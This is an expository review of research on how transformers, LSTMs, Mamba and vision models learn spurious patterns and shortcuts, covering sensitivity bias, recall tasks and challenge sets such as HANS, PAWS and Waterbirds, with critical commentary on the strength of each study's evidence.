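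The best remedy was to add sparse and dense strings to the training data. Error rates fell sharply, and 6 of 25 runs had no detectable errors. The paper's conclusion overstates this result by describing longer-tailed data as working perfectly, since the other 19 runs still made some mistakes. Even so, adding this data reduced errors far more than any change to the model except replacing it with an LSTM.

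The authors hypothesize that these glitches are linked to hallucination in large language models, but they say that confirming or refuting this is far outside the scope of their paper. They also exclude errors about the outside world, which they think may have nothing to do with attention glitches.

### A preference for simple rules

Flip-flop strings favour recurrence. Other small tasks favour attention, and the results on those tasks matter more for spurious patterns. They rely on a measure called sensitivity, which applies to any rule f that turns a string of n bits into a single bit. For a given string, count the positions at which flipping one bit would change the output. The sensitivity of the rule is the average of this count over all 2ⁿ strings:

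s(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of positions i where flipping bit i of x changes f(x))

If the rule copies the first bit, only that position matters, so the sensitivity is 1 however long the string is. For the majority of three bits, the strings 000 and 111 contribute nothing, because one flip doesn't change the majority. Each of the other six strings has two positions that matter. In 110, for example, flipping either of the 1s changes the majority, but flipping the 0 doesn't. The average over all eight strings is 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5. For the parity of n bits, every flip changes the output, so the sensitivity is n, the highest possible value. A rule that assigns outputs by coin toss has a sensitivity of about n/2.

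*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) first measured the sensitivity of untrained models. With weights picked at random from a wide range, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, and LSTMs computed more sensitive ones. With the smaller starting weights common in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until the models had memorised every label. Random labels follow no rule, so the sensitivity of the learned function depends on how the model labels strings it hasn't seen. The transformers again learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

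This difference matters when the true rule depends on only a few of the bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to compute the parity of 4 bits in a 40-bit string, with the other 36 bits irrelevant. The transformers learned the rule and applied it to new strings, while the LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the training strings but stayed close to chance on new ones. When the rule was the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs generalised easily, while the transformers struggled even to fit the training data.

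The transformers also classified new strings correctly when 5% to 20% of the training labels for the four-bit parity were wrong. Their accuracy on the training data levelled off at the share of labels that were correct, which means they did not memorise the errors, though some began to after much longer training. In a test on random rules that depended on 5 of 50 bits, with 10% false labels, transformers learned all ten rules, while LSTMs memorised the training data and did poorly on new strings.

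A preference for low sensitivity would produce this behaviour. Suppose a string and all its neighbours (strings that differ from it in one bit) should have the output 0, but the training data mislabel the string as 1. A model that memorises the label must output 1 for the string and 0 for every neighbour, which makes the function sensitive at all n positions of that string. Ignoring the label lowers training accuracy slightly but keeps sensitivity low.

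Bhattamishra and colleagues, however, say that the bias does not directly explain why transformers succeed on rules with few relevant bits, and that they don't know why LSTMs overfit. LSTMs did learn the four-bit parity when the strings had 20 bits instead of 40. Transformers and LSTMs performed about equally on versions of the tasks with strings of varying length.

Later work supports the claim that transformers are biased toward low-sensitivity functions. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give a theoretical reason for this bias. The weight settings that make a transformer sensitive to many input positions are isolated from one another, so training is unlikely to land on one and generalise from it. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, link low sensitivity to robustness, since a model whose output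 rarely changes when one part of its input changes will tolerate some corruption of that input.

The same preference could make a model rely on a spurious pattern. Suppose one word predicts the right label in nine training examples out of ten, while the true rule depends on how several words relate. A model that favours low sensitivity might adopt the one-word rule and treat the tenth example as noise. McCoy and colleagues found a similar ratio in MNLI, where 261 of the 2,419 examples that bear on the word-overlap rule, or 11%, contradict it. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers disregarded false labels when about that share of the training labels was false. The analogy is loose, though, because the 261 examples follow a pattern that a model could learn, unlike random errors, and none of these studies measured whether word overlap is a low-sensitivity rule for sentence pairs.

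### When noise changes which rule is best

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) added noise to the inputs instead of the labels. They computed the correct label for each clean string, then flipped each bit of the string with probability p. They trained models on the corrupted strings and tested whether the models could label clean ones.

Input noise can change which rule predicts best. Take a rule that outputs 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and let p be 0.3. When the corrupted bits are 111, the chance that the original bits were also 111 is 0.7³, or 34%, so the label is more likely to be 0. The best prediction is then 0 for every string. A model that always predicts 0 does as well as the training data allow without having learned the rule.

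For majority, by contrast, the best guess under the same noise is still the majority of the corrupted bits. When the corrupted bits were 110, the original had a majority of 1s 62% of the time, and when they were 111, it did 78% of the time. Applying the function to the corrupted bits also gives the best guess for the majority of any odd number of bits, and for parity.

The transformers did well on these rules. Peters and colleagues ran 300 trials of each architecture on the majority of 5 bits out of 20, 5 out of 40 and 3 out of 50. The median transformer beat the best LSTM, even with modest noise. Both architectures often failed on the parity of 4 bits out of 20, but transformers succeeded more often once there was noise. The transformers' advantage nearly disappeared on majority rules with an even number of relevant bits. With four relevant bits, for example, a tie counts as a 1, so 11 of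 the 16 combinations have the output 1, and enough noise makes "always 1" the best guess.

Majority and parity are unusual cases. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random rules, each depending on some of the bits in a ten-bit string, and trained transformers on them at various noise levels. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted validation strings, with little overfitting. On clean strings, they succeeded only when the best rule for the corrupted data was nearly the same as the true one. Testing only on corrupted data would not have revealed the failures on clean strings.

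This seems to conflict with Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose transformers learned random rules well, but the kind of noise explains the difference. The true rule is still the best predictor after 10% of the labels are flipped at random, but it may not be after the inputs are flipped.

It also means that a preference for simplicity isn't necessary to explain most of these failures. Any model that minimised its training loss would learn the wrong rule if the wrong rule predicted the corrupted data better. Peters and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they designed a trap to separate the two causes. The true rule in the trap outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. At p = 0.2, a much less sensitive rule predicts the corrupted data almost equally well, so accuracy gives a model little reason to choose between them. The transformers moved towards the simpler rule.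 When an extra term in the training loss rewarded sensitivity, they learned the true one, although only if the experimenters set the strength of the reward within a narrow range. (The paper's abstract describes the extra term as a penalty on high sensitivity, which is backwards.)

Replacing the transformer with an LSTM didn't solve the problem. In this experiment, the transformers' bias led them to a plausible but wrong general rule, while the LSTMs, which lacked that bias, memorised the training strings and learned no general rule. The noise levels were high, and below about 10% noise the best rule for the corrupted data was usually the true one. Peters and colleagues suggest that noisy text could similarly keep language models from learning exact skills such as arithmetic, but they tested only strings of bits.

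### Recalling items from the text

Copying and looking things up are closer to what people ask language models to do. Attention does better on these tasks in both theory and experiment, because a recurrent model has to fit the whole text into a fixed-size state.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit on copying by counting. Suppose a model reads a string of L tokens from a vocabulary of V words and then has to write it out again. If its state holds b bits, it can be in at most 2ᵇ different conditions when it finishes reading. Each condition leads to one output, so the model can copy at most 2ᵇ of the Vᴸ possible strings. On a random string, therefore,

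probability of a perfect copy ≤ 2ᵇ / Vᴸ

Storing 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 1,000 × log₂ 50,000 bits, or about 15,600. Each missing bit halves the maximum share of strings that the model can copy, so with ten bits too few it can copy at most about one string in a thousand. This limit doesn't apply to a transformer in the same way, since the keys and values it stores grow with the text. The paper also proves that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size. In its experiments, transformers learned to copy more efficiently than state-space models and generalised better to longer strings.

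At 16 bits per number, 15,600 bits is only about 980 numbers. A single Mamba layer with 1,536 channels and 16 numbers per channel holds 24,576, which is enough for 25,000 random tokens if the layer could use every bit. Ordinary text needs less space per token than random text because much of it is predictable. If a model of that size fails on a few hundred tokens, it's probably because it hasn't learned to use its state well, rather than because the state is too small.

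*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-query associative recall, a task that tests lookup instead of copying. The input lists pairs of keys and values, such as "A 4 B 7 C 2", and later repeats the keys in random places among filler tokens. At each repeated key the model has to give the matching value, so it should answer a later B with 7. Each input requires several lookups because ordinary language does too. A name may recur many times in a text, and each time the model needs the earlier information about it.

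*Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used this task to look for spurious patterns. In the standard version, all the pairs come at the start of the text, so a model could learn either to look things up or just to remember whatever comes first. A Mamba model with about 130 million parameters scored 99.72% on this version. Without retraining, its accuracy fell to 15.44% when the pairs came at the end and to 22.37% when they were scattered. Pythia, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same data, stayed near 94%.

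This is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos et al., and another test confirms it. You et al. gave Mamba texts in which the same key appeared with a different value in each of four regions. A model trained with the key-value pairs at the start mostly returned the value from the first region, and a model trained with the pairs at the end returned the value from the last.

Another test used two-token keys that all ended in the same token, so a model had to use the first token to tell them apart. Mamba lost a third of its accuracy, while Pythia lost almost none. You et al. also tried to fix Mamba, first with a larger state and then with a "global selection" module, which lets distant tokens influence what the state keeps.

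| Model | Pairs moved to the end | Pairs scattered | Keys with the same last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 93.75% | 94.31% | 99.99% |
| Mamba | 15.44% | 22.37% | 66.01% |
| Mamba, state doubled | 40.22% | 31.88% | 78.90% |
| Mamba, state quadrupled | 35.89% | 32.88% | 57.11% |
| Mamba, global selection | 41.97% | 35.73% | 81.46% |

Quadrupling the state helped less than doubling it on two of the three tests, which suggests that lack of space was not the whole problem. Global selection was the best of the repairs, but Mamba still scored far below Pythia when the pairs moved. Changing the training data helped more than any of these repairs. A standard Mamba trained on scattered pairs scored 78% or higher wherever the pairs were. Similarly, in the flip-flop experiments, varied training strings worked better than most changes to the model.

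Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Mamba scored 0% on two-token values after training only on one-token values, which You and colleagues take as evidence of a second kind of shortcut. But a model that has never had to give a two-token answer may fail for simpler reasons, and they don't report how Pythia did after the same training. Their claim that two other attention-free models, Hyena and RWKV, lack Mamba's positional shortcut is also weakly supported. With one-token keys and values, both models scored below 5% whenever the pairs were moved or scattered, even after training on scattered pairs. Because they failed the task itself, their results offer little evidence about whether they use the shortcut.

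### Separating recurrence from the rest of Mamba

Mamba's difficulties could come from its short convolution rather than its recurrence. Before each state update, this convolution combines each token with the three before it in a weighted sum, using learned weights. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this step causes problems of its own.

In their clearest task, each example lists five different orderings of the same three numbers, such as 28, 92 and 37, with other numbers between them. The example ends with one of the five in reverse, and the model has to identify which one it was. A transformer solved the task, but Mamba reached 100% accuracy only on the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones, even when every number in them had appeared in training.

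The convolution makes reversal hard to recognise because its weights depend on position. If the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, and its reverse gives 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20. The state-space part of the model receives two unrelated numbers for the same set of tokens. With equal weights, both sequences would give the same sum.

Chen and colleagues then added a path to Mamba that carries the original tokens around the convolution, together with a signal for each token's position. With these changes, Mamba learned to match reversed sequences. They also put a convolution before a transformer's attention and tested it on a different task, in which pairs of symbols stand for operations and the model has to predict the meaning of a pair that was not in its training data. It can work out the answer from the two symbols separately or give the pair the same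 meaning as its mirror image. An ordinary transformer may do either, depending on the size of its starting weights. With the convolution, the transformer favored the first solution and had difficulty learning the second, as Mamba did.

This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of two finished models, because only one component changes at a time (or two, in the repaired Mamba). It also gives reason not to attribute every gap between Mamba and a transformer to the difference between recurrence and attention. The positional shortcut, too, may not come from recurrence alone. You et al. attribute it partly to the short convolution, because Mamba uses the convolution's output to set how much of the old state to keep.

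*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports Mamba's selection mechanism with proofs about a simplified model that has one Mamba layer, no convolution and a small feed-forward network. In one setting, each text contains tokens that support the correct label, a smaller number that support the wrong one, and filler. The paper proves that training aligns the gate, which controls what enters the state, with the tokens that matter for the label and not with filler. The number of training examples required grows as 1/(α_r − α_c)², where α_r is the share of tokens that support the correct label and α_c is the share that support the wrong one. For example, if α_c is 20%, reducing α_r from 30% to 25% quadruples the number of examples required.

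So attention isn't the only mechanism that can learn to ignore irrelevant tokens. But the proof defines relevance by the labels in the data. A spurious pattern also predicts those labels, so a gate trained on them would presumably favour it too.

### From toy tasks to language

The choice of task largely determines which architecture does better. LSTMs are better at flip-flop strings and full parity, which suit a model that updates a small memory one step at a time. Transformers are better at lookup and at rules with a few relevant positions, which suit a model that can access a particular token directly. Most real documents require both abilities. A summary of a contract, for instance, may depend on the latest amendment to a clause and on a definition fifty pages earlier. An average score over toy tasks would poorly predict performance on such a summary unless the tasks were weighted roughly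 by how often contracts require them.

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that their result largely didn't carry over to real text. They measured sensitivity in models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. As with bits, both architectures learned simple functions first and more sensitive ones later. But the transformers didn't consistently end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. This weakens any argument that uses the simplicity bias to predict how transformers treat spurious words in real sentences.

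There is further evidence of flip-flop errors in English text. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* tested several pretrained transformers, including GPT-2 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, on an English version of the task. "Alice turns the light on" was a write, "Bob eats a banana" was an ignore, and the model had to identify whether the light was on or off. Larger models did better, but all of them got worse as the text grew longer. The paper didn't test any recurrent language models this way, so the results can't show whether recurrence would have helped. The models might also have failed for other reasons, such as misinterpreting the examples in the prompt.

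Of these tasks, recall is probably the most relevant outside the laboratory, because it has a measured connection to ordinary language that the bit-string tasks lack. *Zoology* traced most of the difference in next-word prediction between attention models and the convolution-based models it tested to words that a model could recall from earlier in the same text.

A model can fail badly on a toy task and still do well on ordinary benchmarks. You et al. also compared their Mamba and Pythia models on general language tests. Mamba had slightly lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at 40.46 against 40.94. It also scored about one percentage point higher on each of three tests of common sense. These tests seldom require a model to look up an arbitrary pair in an unfamiliar place, so they would not reveal the weakness found in the recall task. All the models were small,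 as were those of Chen et al., who leave open whether the biases they found persist in larger Mamba models or in hybrids that also have attention.

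## Challenge datasets that expose spurious patterns

Mamba scored almost perfectly at recalling key–value pairs from the start of a text, but You and colleagues exposed the shortcut behind that score by moving the pairs. Challenge sets apply the same idea to tasks in ordinary language. Researchers find a spurious pattern in the training data and write test examples in which the pattern gives the wrong answer. A model that relies on the pattern will fail on these examples, even if it does well on the ordinary test set. The best-known comparisons of architectures on challenge sets date from 2018 to 2022, before Mamba, and their largest models are small by current standards.

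### How annotation artifacts arise

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the two standard inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Each worker received a sentence, the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise (labeled entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that this procedure leaves clues to the label in the hypothesis itself. They call these clues annotation artifacts.

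In one SNLI example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis says that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral one that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one that she is not taking money for any of her sticks. Each can be written with a simple strategy: make a detail vaguer, add a purpose, or insert a negation. Workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, where a sample entailment described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors". Both words became strong signs of entailment in SNLI.

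Gururangan and colleagues measured how well the artifacts predict the label by training a simple text classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

They then divided each test set into easy examples, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, an inference model that reads sentences with an LSTM, scored 92.6% on the easy part of SNLI and 71.3% on the hard part. The Decomposable Attention model, which has attention but no recurrence, scored 92.4% and 69.4%. On the MNLI test set that matches the training genres, ESIM fell from 86.2% to 59.3% and Decomposable Attention from 85.3% to 55.8%. The model without recurrence lost slightly more accuracy on both datasets.

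The hard examples left after filtering are an imperfect test, though, because they may be hard for reasons unrelated to artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that filtering can also create a new artifact. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed as easy, the word mostly signals one of the other two labels in the hard set. Writing new examples avoids both problems better than filtering old ones.

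### HANS and the pull of word overlap

McCoy and colleagues used templates to write HANS, a challenge set that targets three rules a model might learn from MNLI. The lexical overlap rule treats a premise as implying any sentence built from its words. The subsequence rule applies only to sentences that are unbroken stretches of the premise, and the constituent rule only to those that are complete phrases or clauses within it.

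One template for the subsequence rule is "The N₁ P the N₂ V", where N₁ and N₂ are nouns, P is a preposition and V is a verb. It produces, for example, the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". The hypothesis appears word for word at the end of the premise, so the rule predicts entailment. The right answer is non-entailment, because the lawyer ran. A model can't use plausibility to find the answer, because McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either combination. The rule does give the right answer for the premise "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and the hypothesis "Tourists helped the lawyer".

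HANS has five templates that support each rule and five that contradict it, with 1,000 examples per template, or 30,000 in all. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The last three columns of the table below give accuracy on the examples where the rule fails.

| Model | How it processes a sentence | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
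| Decomposable Attention | Attention, no word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | LSTM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | Recurrence along a parse tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | Pretrained transformer | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50%. On the examples where the rules work, all four models scored at least 93%, so they were answering "entailment" to nearly everything. Crowd workers, by contrast, were almost equally accurate on both labels, averaging 76% on a sample of HANS. Three linguists averaged 97%.

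Unlike the Decomposable Attention model, ESIM had access to word order, but its results showed no sign that it used this information. BERT's average scores hide large differences between sentence types. It scored 39% on items like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which doesn't imply that the presidents saw the tourists. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, it scored 0%. McCoy and colleagues think BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, because it had done well on other tests that require this. They think MNLI did too little to train BERT to apply what it had learned.

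Architecture mattered somewhat. SPINN did better than ESIM on two of the rules after training on the same data, despite a lower MNLI score. But SPINN receives a grammatical parse of each sentence as part of its input, so this advantage comes from the parse and is weak evidence about attention.

In a second experiment, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained the models. BERT and the LSTM-based ESIM then scored 100% on all three rules, but the Decomposable Attention model reached only 26% on lexical overlap. ESIM's original failure was therefore not caused by a limit on what it could represent.

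BERT generalised more widely than ESIM to sentence types missing from the added examples. It scored 84% on sentences such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", which doesn't imply that the banker called the tourists, while ESIM scored 4%. Both scored 0% on unseen passives. BERT's wider generalisation could be due to attention or to its pretraining.

Indirect evidence also suggests that recurrence without pretraining adds little protection. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) describes fine-tuning BERT a second time on training examples that a simpler model had forgotten or never learned. Examples selected with a bidirectional LSTM improved BERT's HANS score about as much as examples selected with a model that ignores word order, apparently because the two simpler models had learned similar shortcuts.

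### Attention and pretraining changed together

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared thirteen models on seven datasets. They trained each model on one source and tested it on a related one, for example training on reviews of American restaurants and testing on reviews of Japanese ones. These out-of-distribution tests did not target a known spurious pattern.

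Their most striking result was on semantic similarity, the task of rating how close two sentences are in meaning. When an LSTM was trained on image captions, its ratings had a correlation of 79.8 (out of 100) with human ratings on other image captions, but only 43.1 on video captions. RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 94.2 on image captions and 94.3 on video captions. The table shows the change in score for this shift and five others.

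| Training source → test source | LSTM | Convolutional | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | −36.7 | −24.1 | −2.3 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| Headlines → other news sentences | −44.5 | −58.7 | −17.1 | −24.7 | −15.8 |
| Short film reviews → long ones | −5.3 | −3.8 | −4.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Long film reviews → short ones | −11.4 | −10.9 | −4.3 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
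| American restaurants → Japanese | −0.2 | −2.0 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Italian restaurants → Chinese | −6.4 | −5.0 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The pretrained transformers usually lost less, and they started with higher scores. But the caption result is far from typical. RoBERTa lost 15.8 points on another similarity shift, and the LSTM lost almost nothing on some restaurant reviews. In the shift from short to long film reviews, BERT Large lost exactly as much as the LSTM. BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base, but its losses were not consistently smaller. RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining data seemed to help more than model size did.

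The pretrained Transformers that Hendrycks and colleagues tested differ from their LSTMs and convolutional networks in pretraining as well as architecture. The LSTMs and convolutional networks started from pretrained word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers learned from a large corpus. Their encoders, which combine the words into a representation of the sentence, started from scratch. BERT and RoBERTa also started with pretrained encoders.

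Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the amount of text alone can't explain the results, because one set of word vectors was trained on 840 billion tokens and BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion. Attention isn't necessarily the explanation either, because BERT learned how words combine from all 3 billion tokens, while a model that uses word vectors has to learn this from the much smaller task dataset.

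Changing only the LSTM's word vectors had a large effect. On the shift from long film reviews to short ones, the LSTM lost 11.4 points with the vectors used in the table and 26.3 points with word2vec, another standard set. That 15-point difference is twice the difference between the better LSTM and BERT Base on the same shift.

The similarity task has another confound. The LSTM encoded each sentence separately, and the experimenters compared the two encodings with a fixed formula. BERT normally takes both sentences as a single input, so its layers can compare individual words across them. An LSTM that could compare words across the sentences might also have lost less.

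Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise unfamiliar text, which a system would need to do to abstain. They set each film-review classifier to flag 95% of texts from unrelated sources and counted how many ordinary reviews it flagged by mistake. The LSTM flagged 85%, the convolutional network 63%, RoBERTa 43% and BERT Base 33%. Again the pretrained transformers did best, but the difference between the LSTM and the convolutional network can't be due to attention, since neither is a transformer.

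Separating the effect of attention from that of pretraining would require testing a pretrained recurrent model. ELMo, a stack of bidirectional LSTMs trained as a language model, was available at the time, but Hendrycks and colleagues didn't include it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tested ELMo alongside an ordinary bidirectional LSTM, two simpler classifiers and BERT.

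"Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data" describes a challenge set for which crowd workers reversed the verdict of film reviews while changing as little else as possible. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The film's genre stays the same, so a model that associates certain genres with bad reviews can't use that association to detect the reversal. An ordinary LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.3% on the original reviews to 55.7% on the revised ones.

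Kaushik and colleagues single out BERT as more resilient on film reviews. This is weak evidence that attention helps beyond pretraining, because BERT and ELMo differ in pretraining text and training objective as well as in architecture. On natural language inference, however, BERT's accuracy dropped by more than 30 points on pairs with rewritten premises. Adding revised reviews to the training data helped the LSTM at least as much as a new architecture could have. After training on both sets, it scored 81.7% on the original reviews and 92.0% on the revised ones.

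### A few hundred counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) most clearly separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained BERT on MNLI from random weights and compared it with the usual pretrained versions and with ESIM.

| Model | Token mixer | Text used to pretrain the encoder | MNLI | HANS |
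|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | LSTM | None | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| BERT Base from scratch | Attention | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT Base | Attention | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| RoBERTa Base | Attention | About 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |

The HANS scores here combine examples where the rules work with examples where they fail, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Without pretraining, neither the transformer nor the LSTM scored higher than that. Pretraining the same transformer raised its score by 12.6 points.

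So attention isn't sufficient for robustness on HANS. The table has no pretrained LSTM, so we can't tell whether attention contributes once a model is pretrained. The BERT trained from scratch was also a poor inference model in general, scoring ten points below ESIM on MNLI, which might have hidden any advantage of its architecture.

Longer training also improves accuracy on HANS. An earlier test of pretrained BERT Base found 53.8% accuracy on HANS. Tu and colleagues trained the model for longer, up to 20 passes through the data, and obtained almost nine points more. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A researcher who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off will therefore underestimate how robust the model can become.

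Tu and colleagues argue that pretraining helps because it lets models learn from the few training examples that contradict the overlap rule, which other models can't do. They count 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, less than 0.2% of the 393,000 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues report a lower count.

To test this, they ranked the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of those with the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steeply for every pretrained model. When the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models were near 50%, no better than the models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. Pretraining had therefore made the models better at using the evidence in MNLI against the overlap rule, but had not itself taught them to reject the rule.

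The scores on the individual rules fit this explanation. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict the lexical overlap rule without falling under the two narrower rules, constituent and subsequence. BERT Base reached 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but only 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

A second challenge set, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), shows how much this depends on the pattern. It targets paraphrase detection, where models can again rely on word overlap. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but different meanings. A common training set, Quora Question Pairs, contains only about 1,000 pairs with identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

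To build PAWS, Zhang and colleagues generated sentence pairs by swapping words within a sentence, using a language model to keep the result fluent, and by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair. After training on Quora pairs, BERT scored over 90% on Quora's test set but 33% on PAWS. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its PAWS score to 85%, while a model that ignores word order failed to learn from the same pairs.

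Pretraining gave little help on PAWS. In tests by Tu and colleagues, pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, a BERT model trained from scratch scored 40.6%, and ESIM scored 38.9%. These small differences are hard to interpret because only 31.3% of the PAWS test pairs derived from Quora are paraphrases. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would score 31.3%, and one that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score 68.7%. A model that guessed "not a paraphrase" for a random quarter of the pairs and "paraphrase" for the rest would score about 41%.

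Tu and colleagues offer two reasons for the contrast with HANS. Only 247 of Quora's 364,000 pairs contradict the overlap rule the way PAWS does. The PAWS pattern is also harder to learn. When they trained models on about 12,000 examples from each set, every model soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with all the examples. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar.

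Training BERT Base on Quora together with several related datasets raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 of the contradicting pairs from Quora lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%, so most of the gain depended on fewer than one in a thousand of the Quora pairs. All of these scores are well below what a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase", so the experiment is better evidence of where the improvement came from than of a solution.

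These results also make success on HANS less impressive, because a model can do well there after learning a few sentence patterns. Tu and colleagues warn that partly hand-built datasets may cover only one kind of distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues' more varied sentences are a harder test of whether a model has stopped relying on word overlap.

### Birds on the wrong background

Researchers have pretrained both transformers and convolutional networks on the same large image collections, which allows a comparison that these language studies lack. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and applies attention across them, while a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) compared vision transformers with BiT, a family of convolutional networks.

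Their main test was Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, most waterbirds are over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The relevant score is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background. A model that learned only the background could have good average accuracy but a worst-group accuracy near zero.

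Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned models that had pretrained on one of two image collections, ImageNet-1k with 1.3 million images or ImageNet-21k with 12.8 million.

| Model | Parameters | Worst group, smaller pretraining set | Worst group, larger pretraining set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
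| Convolutional, R50x1 | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Convolutional, R101x1 | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, R50x3 | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

The small transformer and the R50x1 network are close in size, but which one did better depended on the pretraining. The transformer was ahead by 10.4 points after the larger pretraining and behind by 16.8 points after the smaller. This reversal can't be attributed purely to the number of images, because the transformers in the smaller-data column also used different data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Still, the table contradicts both the general claim that attention protects against spurious backgrounds and the opposite claim.

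The transformers' lead was smaller on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise grey hair, and about 80% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. With the larger pretraining set, the base transformer had a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 89.8% for the best convolutional network.

Ghosal and colleagues also measured reliance on the background more directly, by placing the same bird on both kinds of background and checking whether a correct prediction stayed the same. It did for 93.9% of pairs with the base transformer and 92.9% with the largest convolutional network, a much smaller gap than the nine points between their worst-group scores. The gap may be smaller partly because consistency is averaged over all the birds, while worst-group accuracy covers only the hardest combination of bird and background. But the result suggests that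 the background's overall effect differs only modestly between the two models.

Rare examples mattered here, as they did in MNLI. When Ghosal and colleagues removed increasing shares of the waterbirds on land from the training data, both architectures got worse. The convolutional network declined faster, falling to near chance when 90% of those images were gone. Fine-tuning the transformer after its average accuracy had stopped rising still improved its accuracy on the rare combinations, much as it had for BERT on HANS.

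The difference was larger for pictures with no bird. A model that relies on the background may confidently label an empty lake as a waterbird, just as a classifier described by Geirhos and colleagues found sheep on an empty hillside. Ghosal and colleagues measured how often a model's confidence score correctly ranked an empty scene as more unusual than a real test image. Guessing would give 50%. The base transformer scored 91.0% and the largest convolutional network 59.0%. On the equivalent test for CelebA, which used pictures of bald men, the scores were 88.4% and 85.3%.

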